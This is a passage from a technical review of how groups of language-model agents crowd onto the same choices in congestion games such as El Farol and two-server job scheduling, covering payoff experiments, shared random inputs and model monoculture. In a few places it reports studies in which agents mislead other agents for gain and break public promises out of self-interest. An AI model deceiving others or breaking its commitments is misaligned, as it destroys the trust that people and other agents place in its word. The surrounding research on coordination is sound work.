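Ilami and Heydari measured payoffs directly. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, played El Farol for 20 rounds. Agents who went to the bar scored 10 points each if six or fewer went and −2 if more did, while staying home always scored 1. Every agent learned the previous round's attendance. In some runs, agents could also see the past choices of particular other agents, through a network of between 10 and 90 links, where 90 links let every agent see every other.

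The results are group totals in which each round counts 5% less than the one before. The random and fixed benchmarks below follow from the payoff rule:

| Group | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| Exactly six agents go every round | 821 |
| Every agent goes with probability 0.5 | 510 |
| Every agent goes with probability 0.6 | 375 |
| Qwen agents that see only attendance | 192 |
| Everyone always stays home | 128 |
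| Qwen agents that also see everyone's past choices | 125 |

Agents deciding by fair coin flips would have earned about 4.0 points each per round. The Qwen agents earned about 1.5 with attendance information alone. With full information they earned just under 1, slightly less than if they had never gone out.

A low total alone does not prove that the agents were switching together. Ten agents that each independently went 68% of the time would earn about 199, so a preference for the bar could produce the same loss. The prompt encouraged such a preference by stating that going was usually the better choice.

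The agents' individual decisions provide better evidence of a reaction to recent results. Ilami and Heydari found that agents were less likely to attend after rounds in which more of the others had attended. In El Farol, this amounts to favouring the choice that recently did better. Ilami and Heydari also describe attendance as "flapping", but they chose the payoffs and wording after pilot runs, partly to get this behaviour. With other settings, the agents had all tended to stay home.

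All three conditions for the Minority Game's feedback appear to hold. A crowded bar is worse for everyone in it, agents avoid what recently went badly, and identical agents receive the same attendance figure. This makes the experiment the nearest El Farol counterpart to the illusion of control. However, it had no group of language-model agents that could not see past results, so the drop from 192 to 125 measures the harm from seeing more about other agents, not the harm from adapting to past results.

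Seeing more peers did not always lower the total, which was 196 points with 25 links, about the same as with none. The total also depended on how the links were arranged. With 40 links, it was 163 when the links centred on a few agents and 110 when they formed two tight clusters joined by a bridge. In three other games, where copying others was generally good for the group, seeing more peers helped or made no clear difference.

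Mixing models in a group can help the agents using the less common model. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports El Farol payoffs for groups in which most agents used one of Claude, GPT and Llama and a few used another. The minority earned more than the majority in 16 of the 18 cases. Contrarians have a similar advantage in the Minority Game, but the study is about deception, so some of the El Farol agents may have gained by misleading the others.

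### Crowding without any history

Agents can also make conflicting choices before they have any earlier rounds to adapt to. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play single-round games without communicating, though each copy knew that the others were running the same model. In a two-player game that rewarded different choices, several open-weight models scored close to the worst possible result, which means the copies usually chose the same action. GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model from OpenAI, came close to the best possible result.

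Larger groups were harder for the models. In congestion games with four to six agents and two actions, eight of the eleven open-weight models did worse than players randomising independently at equilibrium. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test the commercial models in these games because of the cost.

Agents in these games could not base their choices on what had recently worked, so they failed only because similar agents reasoned alike. Similar reasoning could also cause an overload in the first round of a repeated game. A poor average over 20 or 100 rounds may therefore include losses that would have occurred even if no agent had adapted.

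### A crowd that settles

Agents in a simulated bar can adapt to crowding without large swings in attendance. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle. The agents could walk one square at a time and talk to others nearby. Nobody told them to visit the bar, but most did. Agents inside learned only whether the bar was comfortable, meaning that it held fewer than 12 agents.

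In all ten runs, attendance rose to the threshold and then settled slightly above it. Agents inside the bar chose to stay put 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded. Those who had been inside longest were the least likely to leave.

Slow movement probably prevented the swings. An agent near the middle needs about five steps to get out, and conditions can improve before everyone has left. The agents also differed in position and memory, so they were not all acting on the same information.

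Attendance was stable but too high for the agents inside to benefit. The simulation has no payoffs, but under the +1 and −1 rule, 13 agents in the bar would mean 13 losers and 7 winners, an average of −0.3. With 11 inside, the average would be +0.1. Takata and colleagues attribute the excess to sociability and reluctance to leave. When a library replaced the bar, agents stopped gathering in groups beforehand. Agents inside a crowded bar would have gained by responding more strongly to the crowding they had just experienced.

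### When agents gain by acting alike

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that adapting raised agents' payoffs. The agents, which used Gemini Pro, bid for shares of a fixed capacity. Each agent pays its bid and receives a share in proportion to it. If two agents each value the whole capacity at 2, both bid 0.5 in equilibrium and make a profit of 0.5 each. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the capacity but makes a profit of 0.9.

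Over repeated rounds, the agents lowered their bids and came close to the best joint result. The solution was largely in their prompt, which included an explanation that lower bids would benefit everyone and advice to match low bids and punish exploitation. Agents told to maximise only their immediate profit moved to the equilibrium instead. Cooperation also failed in larger groups when agents could see only the total of all bids, even though they could calculate their own payoffs from it.

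This does not contradict the Minority Game result, because the best outcome here requires the agents to do the same thing, as in the majority game.

Imitating success can also harm a group even when there is no crowding. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had language models write strategies for games about shared resources and public goods. Simulated users then copied the model and the attitude (selfish or collective) of users who had earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up with little.

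The individual incentive is different in the public-goods game. With 64 players, contributing one point returns only about 0.03 to the contributor, so an agent gains by no longer contributing, whatever the others do. A fixed-rule agent that kept contributing would earn less than the agents that adapted, which is the reverse of the illusion of control.

### The missing Minority Game experiment

No published experiment appears to have put language-model agents into a Minority Game and compared the payoffs of adaptive agents with fixed-rule or random ones. Both George Washington University studies came close, because some of their settings are equivalent to Minority Games. With three agents and capacity for one, or seven agents and capacity for three, going wins exactly when the agents that go are in the minority.

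Johnson's seven-agent version includes agents that always follow their model's forecast and agents that learn whether to follow it, much like fixed-rule and optimising agents. But Johnson compares the two types only on overloads and reports win rates only for the agents that learn.

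## What agents can observe about each other

Every agent in the Minority Game sees the same public record of winning sides and nothing else about the others. AI agents that share a server may see only their own failed requests, or also request counts, an out-of-date status page or a log of everyone's actions. What they see can determine whether they crowd together. In one study of two servers, seeing request counts slowed agents down when both servers worked but saved more than half of their jobs when one was recovering from an outage.

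### One history for everyone

An invented history produces the same fluctuations as the real one if all agents receive it. In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, Cavagna also tried giving each agent its own invented history, and the results matched those of agents flipping coins. Two agents with the same strategy act alike only if they look up the same row of it, and different histories send them to different rows.

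The real record sometimes matters, contrary to Cavagna's claim that it never does. Challet and Marsili's *Relevance of memory in Minority Games* confirmed his claim below the threshold, where crowding occurs. Above the threshold, the real record produced smaller fluctuations than an invented one, because some histories come up more often than others there. A later paper, *Memory is relevant in the symmetric phase of the minority game*, argues that the real record matters below the threshold as well.

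Agents can also use private information that is real. In *Learning, competition and cooperation in simple games*, de Cara, Pla and Guinea had each agent base its strategies on its own recent choices instead of the recent winning sides. With many agents and few distinct strategies, fluctuations were far smaller than in the ordinary game. When agents could use either record, a small share used the public record of winning sides, which lowered the population's total gain.

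### What deployed agents may see

Each kind of information available to AI agents can align their choices or separate them:

| What agents see | How it can align choices | How it can separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own outcomes | A failure that hits everyone prompts the same reaction | Agents that succeeded and agents that failed act differently |
| Total request counts | Everyone sees the same idle option | An agent can work out what share should move, and randomise |
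| A delayed status page | Everyone acts on the same old state | Agents that read it at different times see different states |
| A log of others' actions | Similar agents correct a collision in the same way | Agents can keep to different options once they have split |
| Messages | The same advice reaches everyone | Agents can agree on who does what |

Agents can therefore crowd even when public information is hidden. *HiveMind* (2026), which describes a scheduler for AI agents, gives the example of ten agents that each hit a rate limit and retry independently. Their retries arrive together and trigger the limit again. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes the same problem when agents retry at fixed intervals during an outage, and recommends waiting times that grow and vary at random. These agents crowd by acting at the same time rather than by choosing the same option, and they need no information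 about one another to do so.

### Sixteen jobs and two servers

In their two-server study, Ezaki and colleagues gave 16 agents one job each and four rounds to finish it. In each round, an agent could send its job to server A, send it to server B or wait. Server A could process six jobs per round, and server B could process two. If a server received too many jobs, a lottery determined which ones it processed, and the other agents could try again. Agents could not communicate, and each was instructed to complete its own job.

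The team first ran the game without an outage, using GPT-6 Luna with reasoning switched off. Some groups saw how many requests each server had received, completed and rejected in the previous round. In all 12 of these groups, all 16 agents chose A, the ten that A rejected all moved to the idle B, and the eight that were still waiting all went back to A. In groups without the counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again. The arithmetic favours trying again:

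| Round | Requests with counts shown | Total jobs done | Requests if everyone retries A | Total jobs done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 to A | 6 | 16 to A | 6 |
| 2 | 10 to B | 8 | 10 to A | 12 |
| 3 | 8 to A | 14 | 4 to A | 16 |
| 4 | 2 left | 16 | | |

The first pattern takes four rounds and the second takes three. If a job finished in round 1 counts as no wait, the average wait is 1.25 rounds in the first pattern and 0.875 in the second. The groups without counts averaged 0.83 rounds, slightly better than retrying A every time, because a few of their requests went to B.

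An even simpler rule would have beaten both. If each agent chose A with probability ¾, A's share of the total capacity, the average wait would be about 0.57 rounds. The best possible average is 0.5 rounds, reached when eight jobs finish in each of the first two rounds.

One agent could also have gained by ignoring the counts while the others followed them. If it always requests A, it has a 6 in 16 chance of success in round 1, and if it fails, it has A to itself in round 2. Its expected wait is 10/16, or 0.625 rounds, half that of an agent that moves with the crowd. Ezaki and colleagues did not test this, but the result follows from the rules.

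This is one of the closest counterparts to the illusion of control among language-model agents. Crowding lowered each agent's chance of success, and the agents all moved at once to the server that the latest counts favoured. They did worse than agents choosing at random and worse than a lone agent with a fixed rule would have done. Some of the delay did not come from adapting, because all 16 agents chose A in round 1, before there was any result to react to, leaving B idle.

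The counts lengthened the average wait in all four no-outage comparisons, which covered two models and two sets of instructions:

| Model and instructions | Average wait with counts shown (rounds) | Average wait with counts hidden (rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, basic instructions | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| GPT-6 Luna, also told how A could recover | 1.17 | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, basic instructions | 1.02 | 0.90 |
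| Claude Haiku 5.5, also told how A could recover | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Every job in these runs still met its deadline. If the deadline had come one round earlier, the first pattern would have left two jobs unfinished and retrying A would have left none.

### When the same counts help

In the main experiment, A was down for the first two rounds and worked again from the third. Agents also saw a status report that was two rounds old. It gave A's capacity as six while A was down and as zero once A had recovered, so it was wrong about A in every round. (Acting on stale reports can cause herding by itself, as in Mitzenmacher's model of server queues.)

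Claude Haiku 5.5 agents with the basic instructions missed 74.0% of deadlines when they could not see the request counts. That is almost exactly the rate expected if B worked at full capacity in only two of the four rounds and finished four of 16 jobs. None of these groups tried A after it had recovered. When agents saw the counts, they missed only 19.8% of deadlines. In nine of the 12 groups, an agent succeeded at A in round 3, and the others could see this in the counts before the last round.

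The counts helped here because they gave the agents important information they lacked. Without an outage, the counts had mainly shown where most agents had just gone. Even so, a fixed rule would have done nearly as well. If every agent had always requested A, 12 of the 16 jobs would have finished and 25% of deadlines would have been missed.

The counts can show server A's recovery only if an agent tries the server. GPT-6 Luna agents with the basic instructions and a compact status report almost never tried it, and they missed about 61% of deadlines with the counts and 64% without them. With the counts, a 69-word explanation of how A could recover reduced the share of missed deadlines to 6.8%, while a reminder of similar length that only repeated existing rules reduced it to 51.6%.

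### A success that everyone hears about

Ezaki and colleagues then tested how agents respond to another agent's success. They scripted the first three rounds so that nine jobs remained with one round to go. By then, A had recovered and one agent had just succeeded there, but the status report still showed A as unavailable. In half of the runs, the remaining agents saw a record of the success.

At most eight of the nine jobs could finish, for example with seven requests to A and two to B. If m agents choose A and the rest choose B, the number completed is

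min(m, 6) + min(9 − m, 2)

If each agent chooses A independently with probability p, the expected number peaks at 7.40 when p is about 0.74. Five models, with 24 groups of nine agents in each condition, all fell short of this:

| Model | Requests to A without the record (of 216) | Requests to A with it (of 216) | Jobs completed without the record | Jobs completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 113 | 215 | 6.29 | 6.04 |
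| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 | 216 | 5.75 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 216 | 2.12 | 6.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 201 | 212 | 6.21 | 6.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 96 | 69 | 5.88 | 4.88 |

Four of the five models sent nearly every request to A and left B idle. (Opus refused to answer the other four times.) An agent that chose A along with the eight others had a 67% chance of success, but would have been certain to succeed with B. Gemini instead sent too many jobs to the smaller server.

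The record nearly tripled the number of jobs Sol completed, despite crowding requests onto A, though the result was still 1.4 jobs below the best random choice. The loss was clearer when the team cut A's capacity to three. Knowing about a recent success then raised the share of Luna's requests going to A from 36% to 91%, and the group completed 3.75 jobs, compared with 4.71 without the record.

Whether a crowd at A wastes anything depends on the numbers. With n jobs left, h rounds to go and capacities a and b, sending everything to A loses

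min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

jobs. That is two jobs in the main test (8 − 6) and two when A's capacity is three (5 − 3). With six jobs left instead of nine, or with a second round to go, it is zero. Haiku's agents, which always chose A after seeing the record, matched these predictions exactly.

Telling the agents how many of them were active did not solve the problem. When told in the prompt that nine agents were still active, Haiku's agents all kept choosing A. Luna's agents sent more requests to A with one layout of the status report and fewer with the other.

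### Identical and distinct numbers

Agents with identical prompts have the same probability of choosing each server, so at best they act like a group in which each member tosses a coin with the same bias. A simple remedy is to give each agent something different to read. Ezaki and colleagues added a random number between 0 and 1 to each prompt and labelled it a private draw, but didn't tell the agents how to use it.

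The number might help simply by being there, so they compared two ways of handing out the same 24 numbers. In one, all nine agents in a group received the same number. In the other, they received nine different ones. Each number appeared nine times either way, so the two conditions used exactly the same prompts, grouped differently. The average number of jobs completed, out of a possible eight, was as follows:

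| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol's agents chose A almost equally often in both conditions, 160 times out of 216 with shared numbers and 158 with different ones. The loss came from agents in the same group tending to make the same choice. With a shared number, 17 of the 24 groups sent every job to A, while the other seven sent most of their jobs to B and each finished only two to four. An earlier test suggests that Sol's agents treated the number as a threshold, since they never chose B when it was below 0.7 but did so in 44 of 66 cases when it was higher.

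In this comparison, as in Cavagna's, a meaningless input aligns agents when they share it and separates them when each has its own. Whether private numbers help depends on the model, however. Haiku did not respond to the numbers at all, and Luna's small gain could be chance. The team did not run this comparison with Opus, which in the previous test had refused 72 of 216 requests containing a private number and completed fewer jobs with the numbers than without them.

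An explicit rule worked for Haiku. When the prompt told agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose B and everyone else to choose A, both Haiku and Sol followed the rule perfectly and completed 7.46 jobs. They fell short of eight because chance still decided how many agents in each group had low numbers.

Agents' inputs also have to differ in the part that the model uses. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked agents in groups of four to decide separately whether to take part in an activity. Ideally, one third would take part, and the penalty was the squared difference between the actual share and one third. This penalty would average 0.056 if each agent took part at random with probability one third. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash often behaved as if they divided an identifier in the prompt by its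 largest possible value and took part if the result was below one third.

When each agent had its own random identifier, the penalty was between 0.041 and 0.051. When all four agents saw the same identifier, about 90% of groups were unanimous and the penalty was around 0.2. Identifiers that began with the time of creation raised the penalty above 0.36. Each agent had a different one, but they all started with the same low digits, so more than 90% of agents took part. Many databases and online services use this kind of identifier.

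### Seeing what others did

A log of past actions gives agents more information than request counts do, but similar agents may draw the same conclusion from it. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model had ten steps to collect eight balls. A ball counted only if exactly one agent picked it, and each agent could see the other's past actions. With the randomness in the models' output turned off, the pairs never finished. They collided by picking the same ball, revised their choices in the same way and collided again.

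Choosing at random helps only partly, because two agents that draw from the same distribution over K balls pick different ones with probability at most 1 − 1/K, which is 7/8 at the start and 1/2 when two balls are left. Labelling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help by itself, because the labels did not determine which balls each agent should take. The labels became useful when agents were prompted to work out a division of labour from them. Across all the tasks in this test environment, including those with targets that agents had to take together, agents prompted this way succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% for agents that tried to predict each other.

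Agents can also settle who does what with a single exchange of messages. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes agents that each broadcast a string of random bits. If the strings all differ, the agents can sort them into a common order and use it to assign roles.

Stable differences between agents can also substitute for communication. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asked groups of GPT-4.1 agents to make guesses that added up to a hidden target, and told them only whether the total was too high or too low. Ten agents that always make the same guess can produce only multiples of ten, so with a target of 47 they would go back and forth between 40 and 50. Giving each agent a persona created lasting differences in how much each contributed. In a preliminary experiment, raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 increased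 the odds of success by about 50%.

### How the shared state is described

In the Minority Game, it makes little difference which public record agents see. Chau, Chow and colleagues studied versions with more than two options in *Multiple Choice Minority Game With Different Publicly Known Histories*, and showed agents, for instance, the most popular option instead of the winning one. The threshold did not move and fluctuations followed the same general trend, although crowding was worst when agents saw the winning option.

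Language-model agents are more sensitive, because they respond to the wording as well as the facts. In the earlier example, Ezaki and colleagues ran an experiment with agents on a circle and did not ask them to line up. The researchers described the other agents' positions with either a summary of six numbers or one of two histograms. The two histograms contained the same data but labelled it differently.

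GPT-5.4-mini agents given the numerical summary synchronised in all 12 runs in which choosing to move forward actually moved an agent forward. They never synchronised when given the histograms. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents showed the opposite pattern when each move was large, synchronising in all six runs with either histogram and in none with the summary. The detail missing from the summary may explain part of this difference. However, in a separate test, GPT agents changed their choices when the same six numbers appeared in a table or next to irrelevant text.

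These agents had no goal and nothing to compete for, so lining up did them no harm. The two-server study found a similar sensitivity in a setting where it affects results. In one test, 12 agents had jobs left, had only ever used B, and knew that A might recover. With a compact status report, about 1% of them tried A. With a longer report that gave the same capacities but listed an observation time for each server, 58% of Luna's agents and 99% of Haiku's tried it. Luna's groups then completed an average of 7.5 of the eight jobs that could finish in that round, while Haiku's, with nearly every agent going to A, completed 6.1.

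## How language-model agents decide differently from the game's agents

The wording of a status report can affect a language-model agent, but not an agent in the Minority Game, which only looks up a row in a table and adds up points. Language-model agents are more likely to crowd into the same choice if they share one model or are poor at choosing at random. But an agent that barely reacts to past results cannot lose by following them, and reasoning about the other agents can either break up a crowd or move it to another choice.

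### Many agents, few distinct rules

The game deals every agent its own random strategies, whereas a thousand AI agents may all run on one model. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how well copies of a model avoid each other. They asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward if their answer differed from that of an unseen partner, who was a person for people and a model for models. The pairs gave the same answer this often:

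| Pair | No reward for differing | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 4% |
| Two different models | 37% | 9% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 27% |

Even when they were trying to differ, two copies of the same model gave the same answer more than a quarter of the time on average. The rate ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B. Pairing different models reduced these matches by two thirds, but people were still better at differing.

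Models from different companies are also less independent than they seem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on a leaderboard of 71 both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so the rate by chance would be 33%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. On a newer legal benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

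Some wrong answers mislead people as well as models, so *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) included a human comparison. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes, while human annotators were worth 5.8 on the same measure.

The evidence from open-ended writing is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported average similarities of 71% to 82% between different models' answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to one prompt resemble each other anyway. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the original study's threshold for convergence, and that study had no human baseline. Some effect survived, since the original pairs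 passed the threshold two to three times as often. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, have since made the human comparison with 23 open-weight models in 13 languages. Average similarity was 0.86 within a model, 0.75 between models and 0.66 between people. (Basque was an exception, with people more alike than different models were.)

None of these studies measured whether agents react alike to the same recent results, which matters most for crowding. Two models can make the same mistakes about law and still respond differently to yesterday's traffic. One model can also follow more than one rule. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) found that the language of the prompt sometimes changed play in repeated games as much as switching models did. Still, agents that share a model will probably follow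 fewer distinct rules than there are agents, which should strengthen the effect.

### A history instead of a score

An optimising agent has to switch when another strategy takes the lead. A language model gets the record in its prompt but doesn't have to react to it. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested how much five commercial models adapt. In their game, six players start with 40 units each. The game lasts ten rounds, and in every round a player gives nothing, 2 units or 4 units to a common fund. Unless the fund reaches 120 by the end, everyone loses their remaining savings with probability p. The group does best by contributing nothing when p is below one half and by reaching exactly 120, or 20 units each, when p is above one half.

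Four of the models contributed about 20 units per player at every positive level of risk, and the fifth, Grok 4.20, contributed far more. Four of the five contributed when the risk was zero and the money could not help anyone. When asked separately which plan paid better, three models mostly answered correctly and changed their answer with the risk, but their contributions hardly changed. Telling the models that only their own cash mattered ended most of the giving at zero risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and its full share at high risk.

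The models reacted to one another. When their partners always gave a fixed amount, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in four models' contributions. But the models' responses were crude. None kept all its money when that was the best reply, and two went on contributing after the outcome was settled.

An agent that ignores results is in effect a fixed-rule agent, so it cannot suffer from the illusion of control, but it can still fail together with its copies. Groups of Qwen3-235B agents usually paid 2 units a round for nine rounds, and then almost all paid nothing in the last. They reached the target in 2% of games, although every group would have reached it if each agent had repeated its previous move. The agents were responding to the round number and not to what had recently worked, so their behaviour only resembles synchronised switching.

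The collective-risk game provides little evidence about following success, because nobody learns their payoff until the end. In the road experiments, agents saw results every day and overreacted to them. Sun and Li attribute the lasting swings in their traffic tests to the model's failure to slow its learning over time, even though its history showed how many days had passed. A cumulative score slows an agent's learning automatically, since one more round hardly matters once a strategy leads by 50 points. A model that relies mainly on the latest result is closer to an agent with a one-round scoring window, the setting in which Satinover and Sornette found a loss of 0.22 points per round.

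Judgement can also reduce the swings. Sun and Li's model sometimes treated a small difference in travel time as unimportant, or avoided sending more travellers onto a route that most already used. An agent that always plays its top-scoring strategy would do neither.

Adapting can break up a crowd that formed for other reasons. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), language-model agents made nearly the same choices on the first day. The market's rules affected how long this consensus lasted, because prices, capacities and ratings responded to what the agents did.

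### Reasoning about the other agents

Satinover and Sornette pointed out that an agent gains by anticipating the others only while the others still optimise in the ordinary way. A simplified game shows why this condition matters. Suppose a first-order agent picks the side that just won. A second-order agent expects this and picks the other side. A third-order agent expects that and picks the side that just won. With only two sides, all odd orders make the same choice and all even orders make the opposite one, so thinking further ahead adds no new options. Among 31 agents, those at even orders win every round if there are at most 15 of them and lose every round if there are more. If all 31 are second-order, the average payoff is −1, the same as if all were first-order.

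The warning also did little harm in the two-road experiments when only 12 of the 50 agents received it. It helps when agents stop reasoning at different depths, as the human drivers apparently did.

Language models reason in this way when they have an incentive to. Ballestero and colleagues used another model to classify their models' written reasoning. When the models were rewarded for giving different answers, their most common approach was to look for an obscure answer, or for one that a partner looking for obscure answers would avoid. The share of such strategic reasoning changed by 68 percentage points, but agreement between copies fell by only 31 points, and copies often chose the same obscure answer. Telling the models that their partner was a copy made little difference on average, although it helped those without a reasoning mode.

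Knowing that a partner is a copy is more useful when the copies have to match than when they have to differ. In the games of Sinishaw and colleagues, several open-weight models did well when matching was rewarded but failed when they had to differ, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well at both. However, the two copies played as "Player 1" and "Player 2", and if they could see those labels, they had a simple way to split up that a crowd of anonymous agents would lack.

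Copies could also reason about what happens if they all change together. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives each pair of agents a similarity between 0 and 1, which is the likelihood that one will depart from a strategy in the same way as the other. Exact copies should then choose whatever rule is best when everyone uses it. In the Minority Game that rule is to toss a fair coin, because the average payoff is highest when everyone picks +1 with probability one half. Satinover and Sornette argued that unlimited reasoning about one another also leads agents to toss a coin. In both cases, the agents have to be able to choose at random.

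### Choosing at random on request

Ballestero and colleagues also asked each model to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Two copies of a model then agreed 12% of the time, less than half as often as when they were only trying to differ. Random picks would have matched about 2% of the time, assuming full lists of 100 for everything except months and letters. Sun and Li cite two studies in which language models playing rock-paper-scissors favoured some moves, although the equilibrium strategy is to play all three equally often.

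Raising the sampling temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more random, may do little to reduce agreement between copies of a model. The setting uses the same kind of formula as the thermal minority game, but it randomizes the choice of the next piece of text, not the choice between options. In the same experiments, copies agreed more at the lowest settings, but the highest settings reduced agreement by an amount that could be chance. Once a model has written out its reasons for an answer, randomness in the last few words may not change that answer.

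Even a small bias can lower the average payoff substantially when all the agents share it. If each of 31 agents chose +1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, the average payoff would drop from −0.144 to about −0.22, as low as in Satinover and Sornette's main example of optimising. But this loss has a different cause. The −1 side would win most rounds, so an agent that followed recent success would gain. Poor randomness contributes to the illusion of control only when the agents' shared bias follows the latest result, because it then removes the noise that could have kept them from switching together.

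The remedy is easy to implement because software can draw the random number and give it to the agent, but some models in the last section's experiments needed to be told how to use it.

### Recognising the game, conventions and messages

A language model's training data may include El Farol and the lesson that a shared forecast defeats itself, but the model may not use that lesson when it plays. When Huynh and colleagues removed the name of their game and its moral wording from the prompt, most contributions stayed about the same. Answering questions about payoffs correctly had not changed how their models played either.

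Conventions are a more promising way out. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites earlier work in which populations of language models settled on shared conventions without anyone directing them. The agents here need a convention that gives them different roles or has them take turns, because one that sent everyone down the same road would be a disaster. The evidence on conventions of this kind is discouraging. Sun and Li cite a study of a repeated game in which two players want to match but prefer different options, and GPT-4 rarely discovered that the players could take turns.

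Messages let agents agree on who goes where, if they keep their promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest in a set of games that includes El Farol. In the paper's version of El Farol, going pays $10 if fewer than half of the agents go and costs $5 otherwise, while staying home pays nothing. Suppose three of ten agents promise to go and seven promise to stay home. One more agent could go and still earn $10, so each of the seven has an incentive to break its promise. If two of them do, all five agents who go lose $5.

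Honest messages can also make agents more alike. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) starts from the finding that language-model agents conform when they interact, so each agent added to a team contributes less independent judgement than the last.

### What could stand in for α

In the Minority Game, α = 2ᵐ/N compares the variety of available strategies with the number of agents. Language-model agents have no equivalent of 2ᵐ, because they don't draw strategies from a known list and a longer history does not multiply the rules they use. In the route-choice study by Goodyear and colleagues, agents with full transcripts crowded onto the same routes more than agents with short summaries.

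A possible substitute is the effective number of independent agents, which both Kohli and *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* take from survey statistics:

n_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the average correlation between pairs of agents. Kohli's nine judges had a ρ of 0.39, which gives the 2.2 votes mentioned above. More judges of the same kind could not raise the total above 1/ρ, or about 2.6 votes. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports 1.6 votes for five models.

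The formula has an exact meaning in the Minority Game if ρ refers to the agents' choices of side. When each agent picks each side half of the time, the variance of A(t) divided by N equals 1 + (N − 1)ρ. Physicists already report this quantity as the volatility, so n_eff is N divided by volatility. Agents who flip coins have an n_eff of N, and agents who coordinate better have a higher one.

The equivalent number of coin-flippers can also be calculated from the travel times in the two-road study by Ezaki and colleagues. A group of n coin-flippers would average 60 + 40/n minutes. The 50 GPT agents averaged 96 minutes without a traffic report, so they split as unevenly as 1.1 coin-flippers would. The numerical report raised the equivalent number to 3.6, and the tip raised it to 10.

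This number is calculated from the result, so unlike α, it cannot predict a result. It does not identify a cause either, because the agents that received the warning and hardly ever changed roads also score 1.1. A closer equivalent of α would be the correlation between agents' answers when each separately receives the same past results, before they share anything.

### The three kinds of agent compared

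Reinforcement learners fall somewhere between the game's agents and language-model agents, because they have no fixed tables but still update by formula. Satinover and Sornette cite research on market-entry games in which reinforcement learning sorts agents into those who always enter and those who always stay out. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* cites a similar result for El Farol. Agents sorted this way no longer chase recent success, which ends the feedback.

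| | Minority Game agents | Reinforcement learners | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they choose | Best-scoring table | Values or probabilities learned from rewards | An answer written in response to a prompt |
| Source of variety | Random tables, relative to N (α) | Different experiences and learning rates | Different models, prompts and private inputs |
| Reaction to results | Automatic | Automatic, at a set rate | From almost none to nearly everyone switching |
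| Reasoning about others | None | Usually none | Possible, but copies often stop at the same depth |
| Randomness | Only to break ties | Usually built in | Unreliable unless software supplies it |
| Messages | None | Usually none | Possible, but promises may not hold |
| Patterns over time | Crowding at low α, good coordination near the threshold | Steady roles, or cycles when learning is fast | Switching together, a crowd that stays put, or rough balance |

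## Where deployed agents could meet this feedback, and how to test for it

Software developers have reported AI agents crowding onto the same work, but few of their reports show the agents following recent success. The Minority Game's feedback requires both, along with options that get worse as more agents choose them. Five settings meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Setting | Do agents do worse when others choose the same option? | Do they act on recent outcomes? | How alike are they? |
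|---|---|---|---|
| Compute queues and rate limits | Yes, near capacity | Often, by retrying or moving after a rejection | Very, if they run the same client software |
| Coding agents choosing tasks | Yes, because a second fix is wasted | Partly, since they react to failing tests | Very, if they share a model and a prompt |
| Trading | Depends on the timing | Yes, if they trade on recent prices | Hard to know, since firms guard their models |
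| Route guidance and car charging | Yes, at busy times | Yes, if they use recent travel times or prices | Very, if one service advises everyone |
| Online marketplaces | Yes for selling the same product, often no for matching prices | Yes, if they can see rivals' prices | Depends on how many models sellers use |

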